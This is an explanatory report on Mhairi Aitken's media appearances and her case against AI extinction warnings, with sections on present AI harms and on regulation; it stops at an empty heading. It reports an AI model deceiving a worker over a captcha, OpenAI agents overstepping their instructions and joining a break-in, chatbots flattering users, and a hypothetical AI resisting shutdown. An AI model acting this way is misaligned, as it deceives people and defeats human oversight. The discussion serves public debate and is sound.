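# Mhairi Aitken's broadcast and podcast appearances on AI risk and hype

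## Who is Mhairi Aitken, and where has she spoken about AI?

Mhairi Aitken is a sociologist who studies the ethics of data and artificial intelligence (AI) at the Alan Turing Institute in London. She often appears on British radio and television and on podcasts. Since 2023 she has publicly argued that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from the harm AI already causes and from the companies that build it.

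Aitken works at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It dates from 2015 and has its headquarters in the British Library, according to its strategy document, *Turing 2.0* (2023). In March 2023, the month of that strategy, its communications director Sophie McIvor was leading a new push for public engagement with AI, as Barker reported in *How can we improve public understanding of artificial intelligence* (2023), so Aitken's broadcast appearances were in line with what her employer wanted.

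Aitken came to AI through work on health data and banking. According to an older speaker page from the Alan Turing Institute, she was at the University of Edinburgh from 2009 to 2018, where she studied the social and ethical aspects of medical research that relies on large datasets. She held public engagement posts at the Farr Institute of Health Informatics Research and the Scottish Health Informatics Programme, and was lead author of an international statement of principles on involving the public in such research. She then moved to Newcastle University, where she worked mainly on a project about machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) in banking. Her background is in social science rather than computer science. In the areas she studied, the people with most at stake may never use the software themselves, such as a patient whose records are used in a study or a customer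 whose loan application is scored by a model.

She joined the Turing Institute's public policy programme, and the University of Glasgow's *Mhairi Aitken* (2024) lists her as Senior Ethics Fellow there in September 2024. The newest dated biography, QuantIC's *Mhairi Aitken* (2025), lists her in the same post in July 2025, leading research on children and AI and also working on data justice, the ethics of generative AI and new AI policy. She also holds a visiting post at Queen Mary University of London and an honorary one at the University of Wollongong in Australia. SXSW London's undated *Dr Mhairi Aitken* agrees on all of this. The institute has been changing, though. An October 2026 job advertisement, the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, lists its mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. Public policy is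 not on that list. This doesn't show whether her own job has changed, but her post is confirmed only as of July 2025.

Aitken was explaining research to non-specialists well before the arguments of 2023. In September 2021, she and James Lloyd, a science writer at the Alan Turing Institute, spent 42 minutes discussing science communication on the institute's *The Turing Podcast*. According to the biography on Thinking Digital's page for her conference talk, *What We're Getting Wrong About the Real Threats of AI*, she regularly performs in the Cabaret of Dangerous Ideas at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe. She has also taken shows based on her research to a science festival, a comedy festival and Belladrum, a music festival in the Highlands, and has performed at ordinary stand-up clubs. The biography describes these performances as a way to involve the public in discussions about data and AI.

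### Why broadcasters wanted AI guests in 2023

The demand for experts who could explain AI began with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. It had 100 million users by the end of January, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Three AI experts on how access to ChatGPT-style tech is about to ...* (2023). ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which learns the patterns in a large body of existing material and produces new text, images, sound or video that fits them. Much earlier AI sorted things into classes or predicted outcomes. Programme makers turned to universities for people to explain the technology. Lara Lewington interviewed Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics about ChatGPT for Radio 4, as LSE (2023) reported in March. At about the same time, Drew Hemment of the University of Edinburgh discussed whether AI was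 "the end of humanity or the next evolutionary step" on BBC Scotland's *Afternoon Show*, according to the university's *BBC Scotland Afternoon Show*.

That framing soon became common. In March, Elon Musk and a number of AI experts called in an open letter for developers to stop work on more advanced systems, and coverage of an "existential" threat grew rapidly from then on, according to a report carried by TVC News. At the start of May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems like ChatGPT, had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*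 (2023) named Hinton among the signatories, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

The statement concerns existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. People who worried about this in 2023 mostly had future systems in mind, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. The statement mentions neither and doesn't describe how AI could cause extinction. In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that institutions should be in place before the danger arrives, which they were not before COVID-19. The release also called for action on the harms people were already experiencing.

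The Herald counted more than 350 signatories and reported that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of the same three companies the week before, with "existential threats" on the agenda. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, later echoed the warning in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) includes this episode in its review of the assumptions behind such fears.

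British experts disagreed, and the headline of UKTN's *AI extinction warning* (2023) included both "fully justified" and "premature". The Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with comments from scientists, gathered ten responses in *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary thought the risk of extinction should be discussed and mitigated, but she ranked human misuse of AI above it. Martyn Thomas of Gresham College thought it prudent to treat an outcome as a threat if nobody could prove it impossible. Noel Sharkey of Sheffield denied that there was any existential threat. Aitken's view was close to Sharkey's, and she called the idea of AI outgrowing and endangering humanity unrealistic and a distraction.

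The Herald quoted Aitken's line comparing superintelligent AI to a Hollywood plot and reported that she "told" it to The Times. The same sentence appears word for word in the Science Media Centre's release, so quite possibly no reporter interviewed her. A count of her appearances should leave it out because it is a written press statement. It is still the clearest dated record of what she thought in the week when interest in the subject was highest.

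### The appearances

Two speaker biographies, from Thinking Digital and Advertising Week, list most of Aitken's national broadcast appearances. Both include *Politics Live* on BBC Two, *Today* and *Woman's Hour* on Radio 4, and Radio 5 Live. Thinking Digital adds LBC with Andrew Marr. Neither gives a date, subject or fellow guest for any appearance. Her podcasts and lectures are better documented. The Scottish AI Alliance keeps a dated list of its podcast episodes, and the Royal Institution published full details of her lecture there. The Story in the Public Square episode *Examining the impacts of artificial intelligence on children with Mhairi Aitken* belongs to her later work on children.

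| Date | Outlet and programme | Subject | Others taking part | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2021 | The Alan Turing Institute, *The Turing Podcast* | Communicating science to non-specialists | James Lloyd | Audio, 42 minutes |
| 10 May 2023 | Scottish AI Alliance, *Turing's Triple Helix* | Ethics and risks of generative AI | Andrew Blance | Audio, 37 minutes; no transcript on the episode page |
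| 17 October 2023 | Royal Institution, Turing Lecture (a lecture, not an interview) | Addressing the risks of generative AI | None; sole speaker | Film |
| Undated | Story in the Public Square | Effects of AI on children | The programme's hosts | Audio |
| Undated | BBC: *Politics Live*, *Today*, *Woman's Hour*, Radio 5 Live | Unknown | Unknown | Mentions in two biographies |
| Undated | LBC with Andrew Marr | Unknown | Unknown | Mention in one biography |

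The evidence for the last two rows is weaker, because the two biographies share much of their content and probably both draw on text that Aitken or the institute supplied, so they count as one source. There is little reason to doubt that she was on these programmes, but it is less clear what she talked about. Thinking Digital describes her as a contributor to discussions "on AI and data", and some of the invitations could have concerned health records or banking and could predate ChatGPT. The LBC appearance can be no earlier than March 2022, when Marr's programme there began. Her *Woman's Hour* appearance is undated. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Gina Neff talks to BBC Radio 4 Woman's Hour* (2023) and Global Player do not name her among the guests on the programme's AI special of April 2023, who they say were Gina Neff, Verity Harding, Sarah Kerruish and the Financial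 Times's AI editor.

These formats also give a guest the least control. *Today* is a morning news programme whose interviews tend to last a few minutes, and on *Politics Live* a guest shares a studio table with politicians and journalists. An academic can make perhaps one point, in answer to a question somebody else has framed. If asked whether AI will end humanity, a guest who thinks that is the wrong question has to spend part of the time saying so. In return, the guest reaches far more people than a lecture theatre could hold, most of whom did not tune in for AI.

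*Turing's Triple Helix* gave Aitken more time. The podcast is made by the Scottish AI Alliance, which carries out Scotland's national AI strategy, and does not come from the Turing Institute despite its name. Other episodes from 2023 cover business purpose, charities and young people, and equality in public services, so Aitken was speaking in a series about the practical use of AI in Scotland. Her episode is titled *Generative AI: Ethics & Risks The Invisible Implications of ChatGPT*. The Scottish AI Alliance's *Generative AI* lists its topics as the current state of the technology, where it affects society most, and how it is likely to develop. Audible's *Generative AI* (2023) gives the running time as 37 minutes.

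The other guest, Andrew Blance, was an innovation consultant at the firm Waterstons. The producers paired an ethicist with someone from industry rather than with a researcher who feared extinction, which suggests a joint explanation more than a debate. The episode came out on 10 May, some days after the news about Hinton and almost three weeks before the extinction statement, so Aitken could not have been replying to that statement. If she recorded it a week or two ahead, as podcast guests often do, she may not have been responding to Hinton either.

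Her largest platform that year was the Turing Lecture she gave on 17 October 2023. It was the second of three in a series called "How AI broke the internet", which the Alan Turing Institute organised with the Royal Institution, a London society known for its public science lectures. Mirella Lapata, a professor of natural language processing at Edinburgh, had opened the series on 22 September by explaining what generative AI is, so Aitken, a sociologist, could go straight to its risks. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, was to give the final lecture on the technology's future.

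*The Turing Lectures* (2023), an advance notice from the Bayes Centre, Edinburgh's data science centre, lists the evening as scheduled from seven until half past eight. It describes a lecture on what generative AI means for safety online and offline, and on how society might reduce the risks. Its examples are disinformation campaigns, deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio of real people) and online harassment. It also includes the question of whether the technology is moving too fast for regulation. The notice does not mention extinction, although by October the subject had been in the news for months.

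In a lecture, unlike an interview, Aitken could choose her examples and the order of her points, and build an argument over many minutes without a presenter pulling her back to killer robots. But nobody was there to press her on the weak points, as a good interviewer or an opponent on a panel might have. The audience was adult, partly in the theatre and partly online, and most had booked to hear about this subject. Ticket holders could rewatch the recording for two weeks, and the Royal Institution tries to put its talks on YouTube within a couple of months.

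Aitken has also spoken on this subject at live events. Her session at the Scottish AI Summit was called "Selling AI: the hype, the FOMO and the fear factor", according to the summit's *Mhairi Aitken*. FOMO means fear of missing out, and the title presents fear of AI, like hype, as something that helps to sell it.

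## Why does she reject warnings of human extinction, and do her reasons hold?

Aitken gave her fullest answer in a print interview with devmio, a platform for software developers. The interview, which ML Conference carries on its website, is undated but almost certainly comes from the middle of 2023, because she mentions OpenAI head Sam Altman touring Europe to meet regulators and treats the EU's AI Act as unfinished legislation. She argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, shifts blame from companies to the technology, and makes AI sound too complex for the public to debate. She also thinks AGI is impossible. These claims are independent, so someone who expects AGI within a few years could still agree that companies exploit the fear of it.

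### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Aitken told devmio that claims of an existential threat were "a deliberate distraction from the discussions of regulation of current AI practices". In a comment piece for New Scientist in June 2023, she wrote that the claims were scary because they were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations" about AI's impacts. In a short print interview that November, Research Live's *Mhairi Aitken in seven* (2023), she said that coverage of superintelligent AI was "distracting from the very real, present risks that AI poses", but did not call the distraction deliberate.

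This distraction argument is a causal claim, and two political scientists in Zurich have tested part of it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, either all about existential risk, all about immediate risks or all about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the May and June studies, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

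On the whole, people who had just read about extinction worried no less about AI's immediate risks than the control group did, which counts against the claim that extinction crowds out present harms. Reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points in February, though the smaller rise in June could have been chance. One result was consistent with Aitken's view. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. The larger June study found no such drop.

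This is good evidence about what people think after reading five headlines, but it can't show the effect of months of coverage. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claimed only that talking about the distant future doesn't automatically make people less alert to today's problems. Aitken's complaint was also largely about policymakers, not the public. In the devmio interview, she worried that voices from Silicon Valley were "beginning to have an influence on policy discussions". Ministers have limited time for AI, and a survey of the public provides little evidence of how they spend it.

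*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful treatment of the distraction argument as it applies to policy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, most of them philosophers, reconstructed the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. In their version, the argument is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and draws politicians towards laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

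They found little support for any of this. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry. They note that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They also cite search and funding data suggesting that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. They accept that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might help with present harms but do nothing about extinction.

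One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party. Most of its examples are American, while Aitken was talking about Britain. Its authors concede that the British government's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, though they think that is normal for an international meeting. What happened inside the British government in 2023 is therefore still an open question, but Aitken offered devmio little evidence on it. She pointed to Altman's tour and to a new British interest in regulation that she suspected had come "at least in part" from Big Tech.

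In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They write that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. This gives Aitken a practical reason to talk about present harms on air. But if extinction stories move the public so little, it's hard to see how they could distract it much.

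The word "distraction" also assumes that the danger isn't real, or is too remote to matter. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to a 2023 Nature editorial that took much the same line as Aitken. Its title sums up the principle that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should discuss it. GZERO Media's *OK Doomer* (November 2023) made the milder reply that the two sets of concerns are not mutually exclusive.

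Critics can doubt that preventing extinction from AI is an urgent priority without denying that AI could be dangerous. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published within days of the extinction statement, Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) argued that a "global priority" should be among humanity's most important and urgent problems. They questioned whether extinction from AI qualifies, but didn't rule out that AI could go rogue. This position is easier to defend than Aitken's because it doesn't depend on knowing what AI will never do.

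### Does it shift blame from companies to the technology?

Aitken told devmio that the illusion of conscious machines is "convenient for Big Tech because it deflects away from their responsibility". In the Research Live interview she objected that talk of superintelligent AI "suggests AI could somehow be accountable for its actions". She has a point about the language, because a headline warning that AI could wipe out humanity names no company, and AI itself cannot be sued.

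But the people who warn of extinction often want companies held responsible. Bareis and colleagues, who think the extinction debate gets in the way of regulating present harms, describe one of the best examples, a Californian bill called SB 1047 that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety testing for AI models and made large technology companies legally liable. This was the bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed, partly out of concern for the state's AI companies.

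Aitken also accuses companies of pushing the extinction story because it suits them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the case at more length for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that reports on automated decision-making. He compares AI executives, who talk up disasters that haven't happened, with American cigarette companies, which called for more research when they faced damaging evidence in 1953. Several AI executives, including Elon Musk, backed the March 2023 call for a moratorium, but none of them kept to it. The EU was negotiating the AI Act at the time. That September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that the companies themselves had designed.

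The timing is suggestive, but an industry can benefit from a story it didn't plan. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives secretly agreed on the strategy. He thinks they more likely noticed the story's power and pushed ahead. If Aitken meant a coordinated effort when she said "deliberate distraction", his explanation is more believable than hers.

Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the tobacco industry. They argue that companies normally play down the dangers of what they sell, and that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. Many technology executives do play down the danger of AI, according to *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers take extinction risk seriously. One of its examples is Altman, whose signature put his company's name on the extinction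 statement. When asked about AI taking over, he said society already knows how to deal with institutions far more capable than any one person. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, made almost the same complaint as Aitken, that current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about AI were speculative.

The academics who signed the statement are even harder to fit into her account. Geoffrey Hinton had already left Google when he signed. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he said in an interview reported in U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*. He also pointed out that far more people work on improving AI than on keeping it under control, particularly at big technology companies. This criticism would be odd if he were speaking on the companies' behalf.

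Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, has also accused big technology companies of distraction, but he told the Guardian in 2024 that they were distracting the world from extinction risk. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), he compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. He argued that people would probably launch a mission to deflect an asteroid, but had met the threat from AI with denial, mockery and resignation. In The World's radio interview *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he contrasted AI tools that people can control with the superintelligence that companies say they want. Aitken also wants AI to be a set of tools, so the two agree on this point despite their opposing accusations.

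Aitken could reply with a point she made to devmio, that the people pushing existential risk were mostly "privileged or affluent", which describes senior professors as well as chief executives. That is a fair complaint about who gets airtime, but it has no bearing on whether their warnings are correct.

Neither Hinton nor Tegmark was answering Aitken personally, and there appears to be no written record of an on-air exchange between her and a guest who disagreed. The most likely place for such an exchange is *Apocalypse (not) now*, an episode of Reasons Revisited, the podcast that the Labour politician Ed Miliband presented with Geoff Lloyd. The episode probably dates from late summer or early autumn 2023, because its notes mention a journal due to launch that October. The other guests were Lauren Goodlad, who chairs a critical AI initiative at Rutgers University, and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder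 of the AI company Inflection.

Suleyman was warning about AI while building large models, the combination Aitken distrusts. Before the UK summit that November, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had felt like "the weirdo in the corner" throughout his career for raising concerns. By his own account, then, he was raising them long before there was an AI Act to avoid. The notes to *Apocalypse (not) now* include no transcript and don't show whether he and Aitken spoke to each other or the presenters interviewed them separately.

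### Does it make AI sound too complex for public debate?

Aitken told devmio that Big Tech's talk of superintelligence was "closing down the discussions" by making AI seem harder to grasp than it is. In the Research Live interview, she objected to describing AI as highly technical because that "closes down discussions and limits who can contribute". In both interviews she called AI a human endeavour. People decide what a system is for, how to design it and where to use it, and she sees those decisions as political, economic and cultural. A tenant can object to a council using software to allocate housing without knowing how the software works.

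It's hard to disagree with that, but it doesn't show that extinction talk keeps people out of the discussion. A machine that turns on its makers is an easy story to follow, and Kayser-Bril, who agrees with Aitken about motive, suspects that politicians and journalists took to it because they found it more relatable than statistical bias.

Trippenbach and colleagues also think that extinction stories put people off, but for different reasons: people avoid thinking about death, are bad at imagining exponential growth, and can't see their own place in the story. Aitken's claim is stronger if she means what the debate leaves out. Bareis and colleagues found little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies in the academic papers they reviewed. The tenant would have most to contribute on those subjects.

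### Is AGI impossible?

"I don't believe AGI will ever be possible," Aitken told devmio. Her reasons were that AI systems are "still only doing what they're programmed for" and that "We're not going to get to consciousness through statistics". The interviewer had just linked the existential threat to a vision of self-conscious AI, so she was partly responding to that framing. But AGI depends on what a system can do, not on whether it has experiences, and she gave no reason why a system without experiences could not do the full range of human intellectual work.

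The main argument for extinction risk doesn't need consciousness either. Swoboda and colleagues set it out in steps:

- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from an AI system. King Midas had this problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that he could no longer eat.
- Whatever goal the system has, certain other things will help it to reach that goal, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources.
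- A system that can improve itself may do so again and again, until it is far more capable than people are.
- When people notice that the goal is wrong and try to change it or shut the system down, the system resists, because either would stop it from reaching the goal.
- If the system is superintelligent by then, people probably lose.

Every step is open to dispute, but none requires the system to feel anything. A chess program, for example, protects its king very effectively, presumably without feeling anything.

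The same authors describe a route to catastrophe that doesn't need AGI, in which malicious people use AI to make weapons. In a 2022 experiment, researchers had a drug-design system generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. This danger would remain even if Aitken is right that AGI will never exist.

Some researchers do hold the position she attacks, though. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024, screened 188 publications and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. A considerable proportion of these tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or some other mental state. One author supposed that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality. The reviewers found many claims in this literature bold and unsubstantiated, and Aitken's objection works well against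 papers of that kind. But they left out books, blogs and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. Their search therefore wouldn't cover Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a main source for the argument set out above.

Her remark about programming has a different problem. Engineers write the procedure that trains a modern AI system, but the system learns its behaviour from data. Aitken relies on this herself earlier in the interview, when she explains that biased datasets lead to discriminatory decisions. Usually nobody has programmed the discrimination. A computer does literally carry out its program, but it may still not do what its makers intended or expected.

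By August 2026 there was direct evidence of the difference. That month METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had acted outside their instructions during a cybersecurity test and taken part in a break-in at another company.

Some critics think people read too much into behaviour like this. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) revisits a well-known story in which OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired to get a human worker to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The model had lost track of the task halfway through, and the people running the test nudged it along. The lie needed no cunning, because the internet is full of accounts of visually impaired people struggling with captchas, and a system that produces plausible text would probably come up with that excuse. This supports Aitken's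 view that apparent intentions are an illusion. It is less reassuring about safety, because a lie can deceive someone whatever produced it.

Breaking into a company's computers is still very far from killing everyone, and the better objections to the extinction argument address that gap. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges each step from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, meaning a system whose goals lead it to kill people. He finished the article in November 2025, before the break-in, so it can't settle what such incidents imply. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts the misalignment step because she doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Both objections could hold even if AGI is possible.

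The psychologist Steven Pinker has raised a further objection, arguing that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. This fits Aitken's outlook better than anything she told devmio about consciousness, because she insists that AI is "shaped by decisions of organizations and people". Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on switching off a superintelligence, since it might outplan them or persuade them not to, but they agree that earlier choices could reduce the danger. The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause also depended on the idea that human decisions shape AI.

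## Which harms does she want discussed, and what regulation does she ask for?

Aitken asks broadcasters and journalists to discuss these harms instead of extinction: biased decisions, bad advice from chatbots, deepfakes, and the poorly paid work that goes into training AI. Each has at least one well-documented case.

### Biased decisions

In *AI is a Human Endeavor*, a devmio interview that ML Conference dates to 29 August 2023, Aitken named policing, immigration, social care and housing as areas where opaque systems make decisions about people's lives. She said that these systems learn from biased data and that people struggle to contest a decision when they can't see how the system reached it.

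Policing shows how bias gets into the data. Police records contain the crimes officers found, which depend on where they looked. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive policing program on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although survey data suggested the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Officers who follow such predictions will record more crime in the same places, making the next round of data more skewed.

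In health care, the best-known case is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Science* in 2019. The program used patients' predicted costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The bias came from the decision to predict cost, not from errors in the spending records, so the case fits Aitken's point about human choices better than her shorthand about biased data.

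The welfare case comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority used a risk-scoring system to pick childcare benefit claims for fraud checks. Lacking Dutch nationality raised a claimant's score. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh repayment rules, not only the software, caused much of the harm.

### Bad advice from chatbots

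Aitken has also pointed to chatbots advising people with eating disorders. The case that made the news in 2023 involved a chatbot called Tessa, not ChatGPT. The company Cass ran it for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa after hearing that NEDA was closing its helpline. Tessa told her that she could lose one or two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. A focus on weight loss can feed an eating disorder, even if most people would find the advice unremarkable. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, the same day as the extinction statement.

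Tessa's designers had limited it to prewritten answers because they didn't think AI was ready for these patients. In 2022 Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Entrepreneur reported that Tessa didn't use generative AI. That was true of the version the designers had tested but, according to Cass, not of the later one. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change, and NEDA said nobody had told it about the change.

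Generative AI may not have been the only problem. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organisation, had complained that Tessa was recommending "healthy" snacks. Cass blamed the prewritten script, but the designers denied writing it.

By 2026 similar complaints about ChatGPT had reached the courts. A coalition of state attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI in June (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026), and Florida sued that month. On 14 October eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice,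 and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also argue that OpenAI makes ChatGPT flatter users and imitate human emotion so that people become dependent on it.

OpenAI replied that its model for teenagers has safeguards against content about self-harm and eating disorders (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The week before, the watchdog Common Sense Media had said that some of the teenage protections don't work as intended. The states still have to prove their allegations, but later events support Aitken's concern about chatbot advice.

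### Deepfakes and the loss of trust

Aitken told devmio that convincing fakes could mislead voters and leave people unsure what was real. Both have happened. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. That August, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Kamala Harris at an airport was an AI fake. Such an accusation is easier to make when people know that AI could have produced the picture.

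Much of the legal action in 2026 has concerned sexual images of real people made without their consent. In January, 35 attorneys general demanded that Elon Musk's company xAI do more to stop its chatbot Grok producing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The EU has banned AI systems that generate such images, including "nudification" apps, from 2 December. Aitken's answer to devmio was entirely about politics. Sexual deepfakes have perhaps been easier to legislate against because banning them doesn't require anyone to decide what is true in an election campaign.

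### The workers in Kenya

When Research Live asked for a little-known social impact of AI, Aitken named the outsourced labour behind it, "such as workers in Kenya identifying harmful content for less than $2 an hour". The figure comes from Billy Perrigo's January 2023 investigation in *TIME*, and she reported it correctly. OpenAI hired the outsourcing firm Sama, whose Kenyan workers read and labelled passages describing child abuse, murder, torture and self-harm for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI used their labels to train a filter that detects such material, which made ChatGPT safer for its users. The four workers *TIME* interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

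Reading the passages harms the workers even if the filter works perfectly. A regulator who tested only the finished chatbot would therefore miss this harm.

### What she wants regulators and companies to do

Aitken rejects the idea that governments must choose between regulation and innovation. She told devmio that society wants only innovation that is safe and useful, and that companies need the "clarity, and certainty" that rules provide. Rules provide that certainty only if they are clear by the time companies have to follow them.

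Regulators also have to check whether companies comply, and Aitken told Research Live that they need up-to-date expertise to scrutinise companies' claims, "know what questions to ask" and anticipate what AI might do in one year or five. NEDA's experience with Tessa shows why such expertise matters, because by its own account NEDA was promoting the chatbot without knowing that the software could now compose its own answers.

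She also wants companies to do more than the law requires. In 2023 she saw the technology industry's "move fast and break things" culture returning, and urged businesses to slow down and resist the fear of missing out. This is the weakest part of her programme, because she doesn't explain why a company would slow down while its competitors carry on. The state suits accuse OpenAI of failing to keep a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and rushing from one release to the next. If that is right, companies' good intentions need to be backed by law.

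Her most distinctive demand is that impacted communities, meaning people affected by a system whether or not they use it, should help to shape it from the start. She wants their voices, rather than those of Big Tech, at the centre of decisions about AI's risks. The Tessa case also supports this demand. Maxwell found the fault in a single conversation because she knew what diet advice does to someone with an eating disorder. But Ostroff had complained seven months earlier, and although some text was removed as a result, the chatbot kept running. People who are consulted also need some power to stop a system, and Aitken says little about who should have it.

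### The EU and Britain since 2023

In 2023 the EU was writing the AI Act, a single law to cover AI in every sector. Aitken expected it to set an international standard, as the EU's data protection law had, because anyone selling an AI product in the EU would have to comply. Britain had instead published principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. She didn't tell devmio which approach she preferred, but she called for international collaboration.

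The AI Act, published in July 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and some attempts to predict whether an individual will commit a crime, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. High-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for loans, are legal but must meet strict requirements. Lawmakers also added a chapter on general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Aitken had described these models as a challenge for the original draft.

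The high-risk rules are the most relevant to the biased decisions on Aitken's list, but they have been delayed. The bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard. In May 2026 the EU postponed the rules for uses such as policing, migration and public benefits to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Aitken thought regulation would remove this uncertainty.

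The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, so the EU began regulating the most powerful models more than two years before most of its rules on biased decisions take effect. The briefing attributes the delay in the rules on biased decisions to missing standards and slow preparations in member states, not to fear of superintelligence, so the delay does not by itself support Aitken's distraction argument.

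Britain still has no general AI law. In September, Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that the country relies on regulators and legislation in areas such as data protection, employment and online safety, although the government accepted that this might not always be enough. The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which lists problems with existing protections much like those Aitken raises, including a lack of transparency, the difficulty of tracing what caused a harm, and the lack of an effective remedy.

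In October the UK government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that by 2 December the government had decided to seek international agreement first, using its 2027 G20 presidency. Aitken wanted countries to work together, but seeking agreement first does not help a tenant who, in the meantime, can't find out why a computer turned down a housing application.

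### Who was at Bletchley Park?

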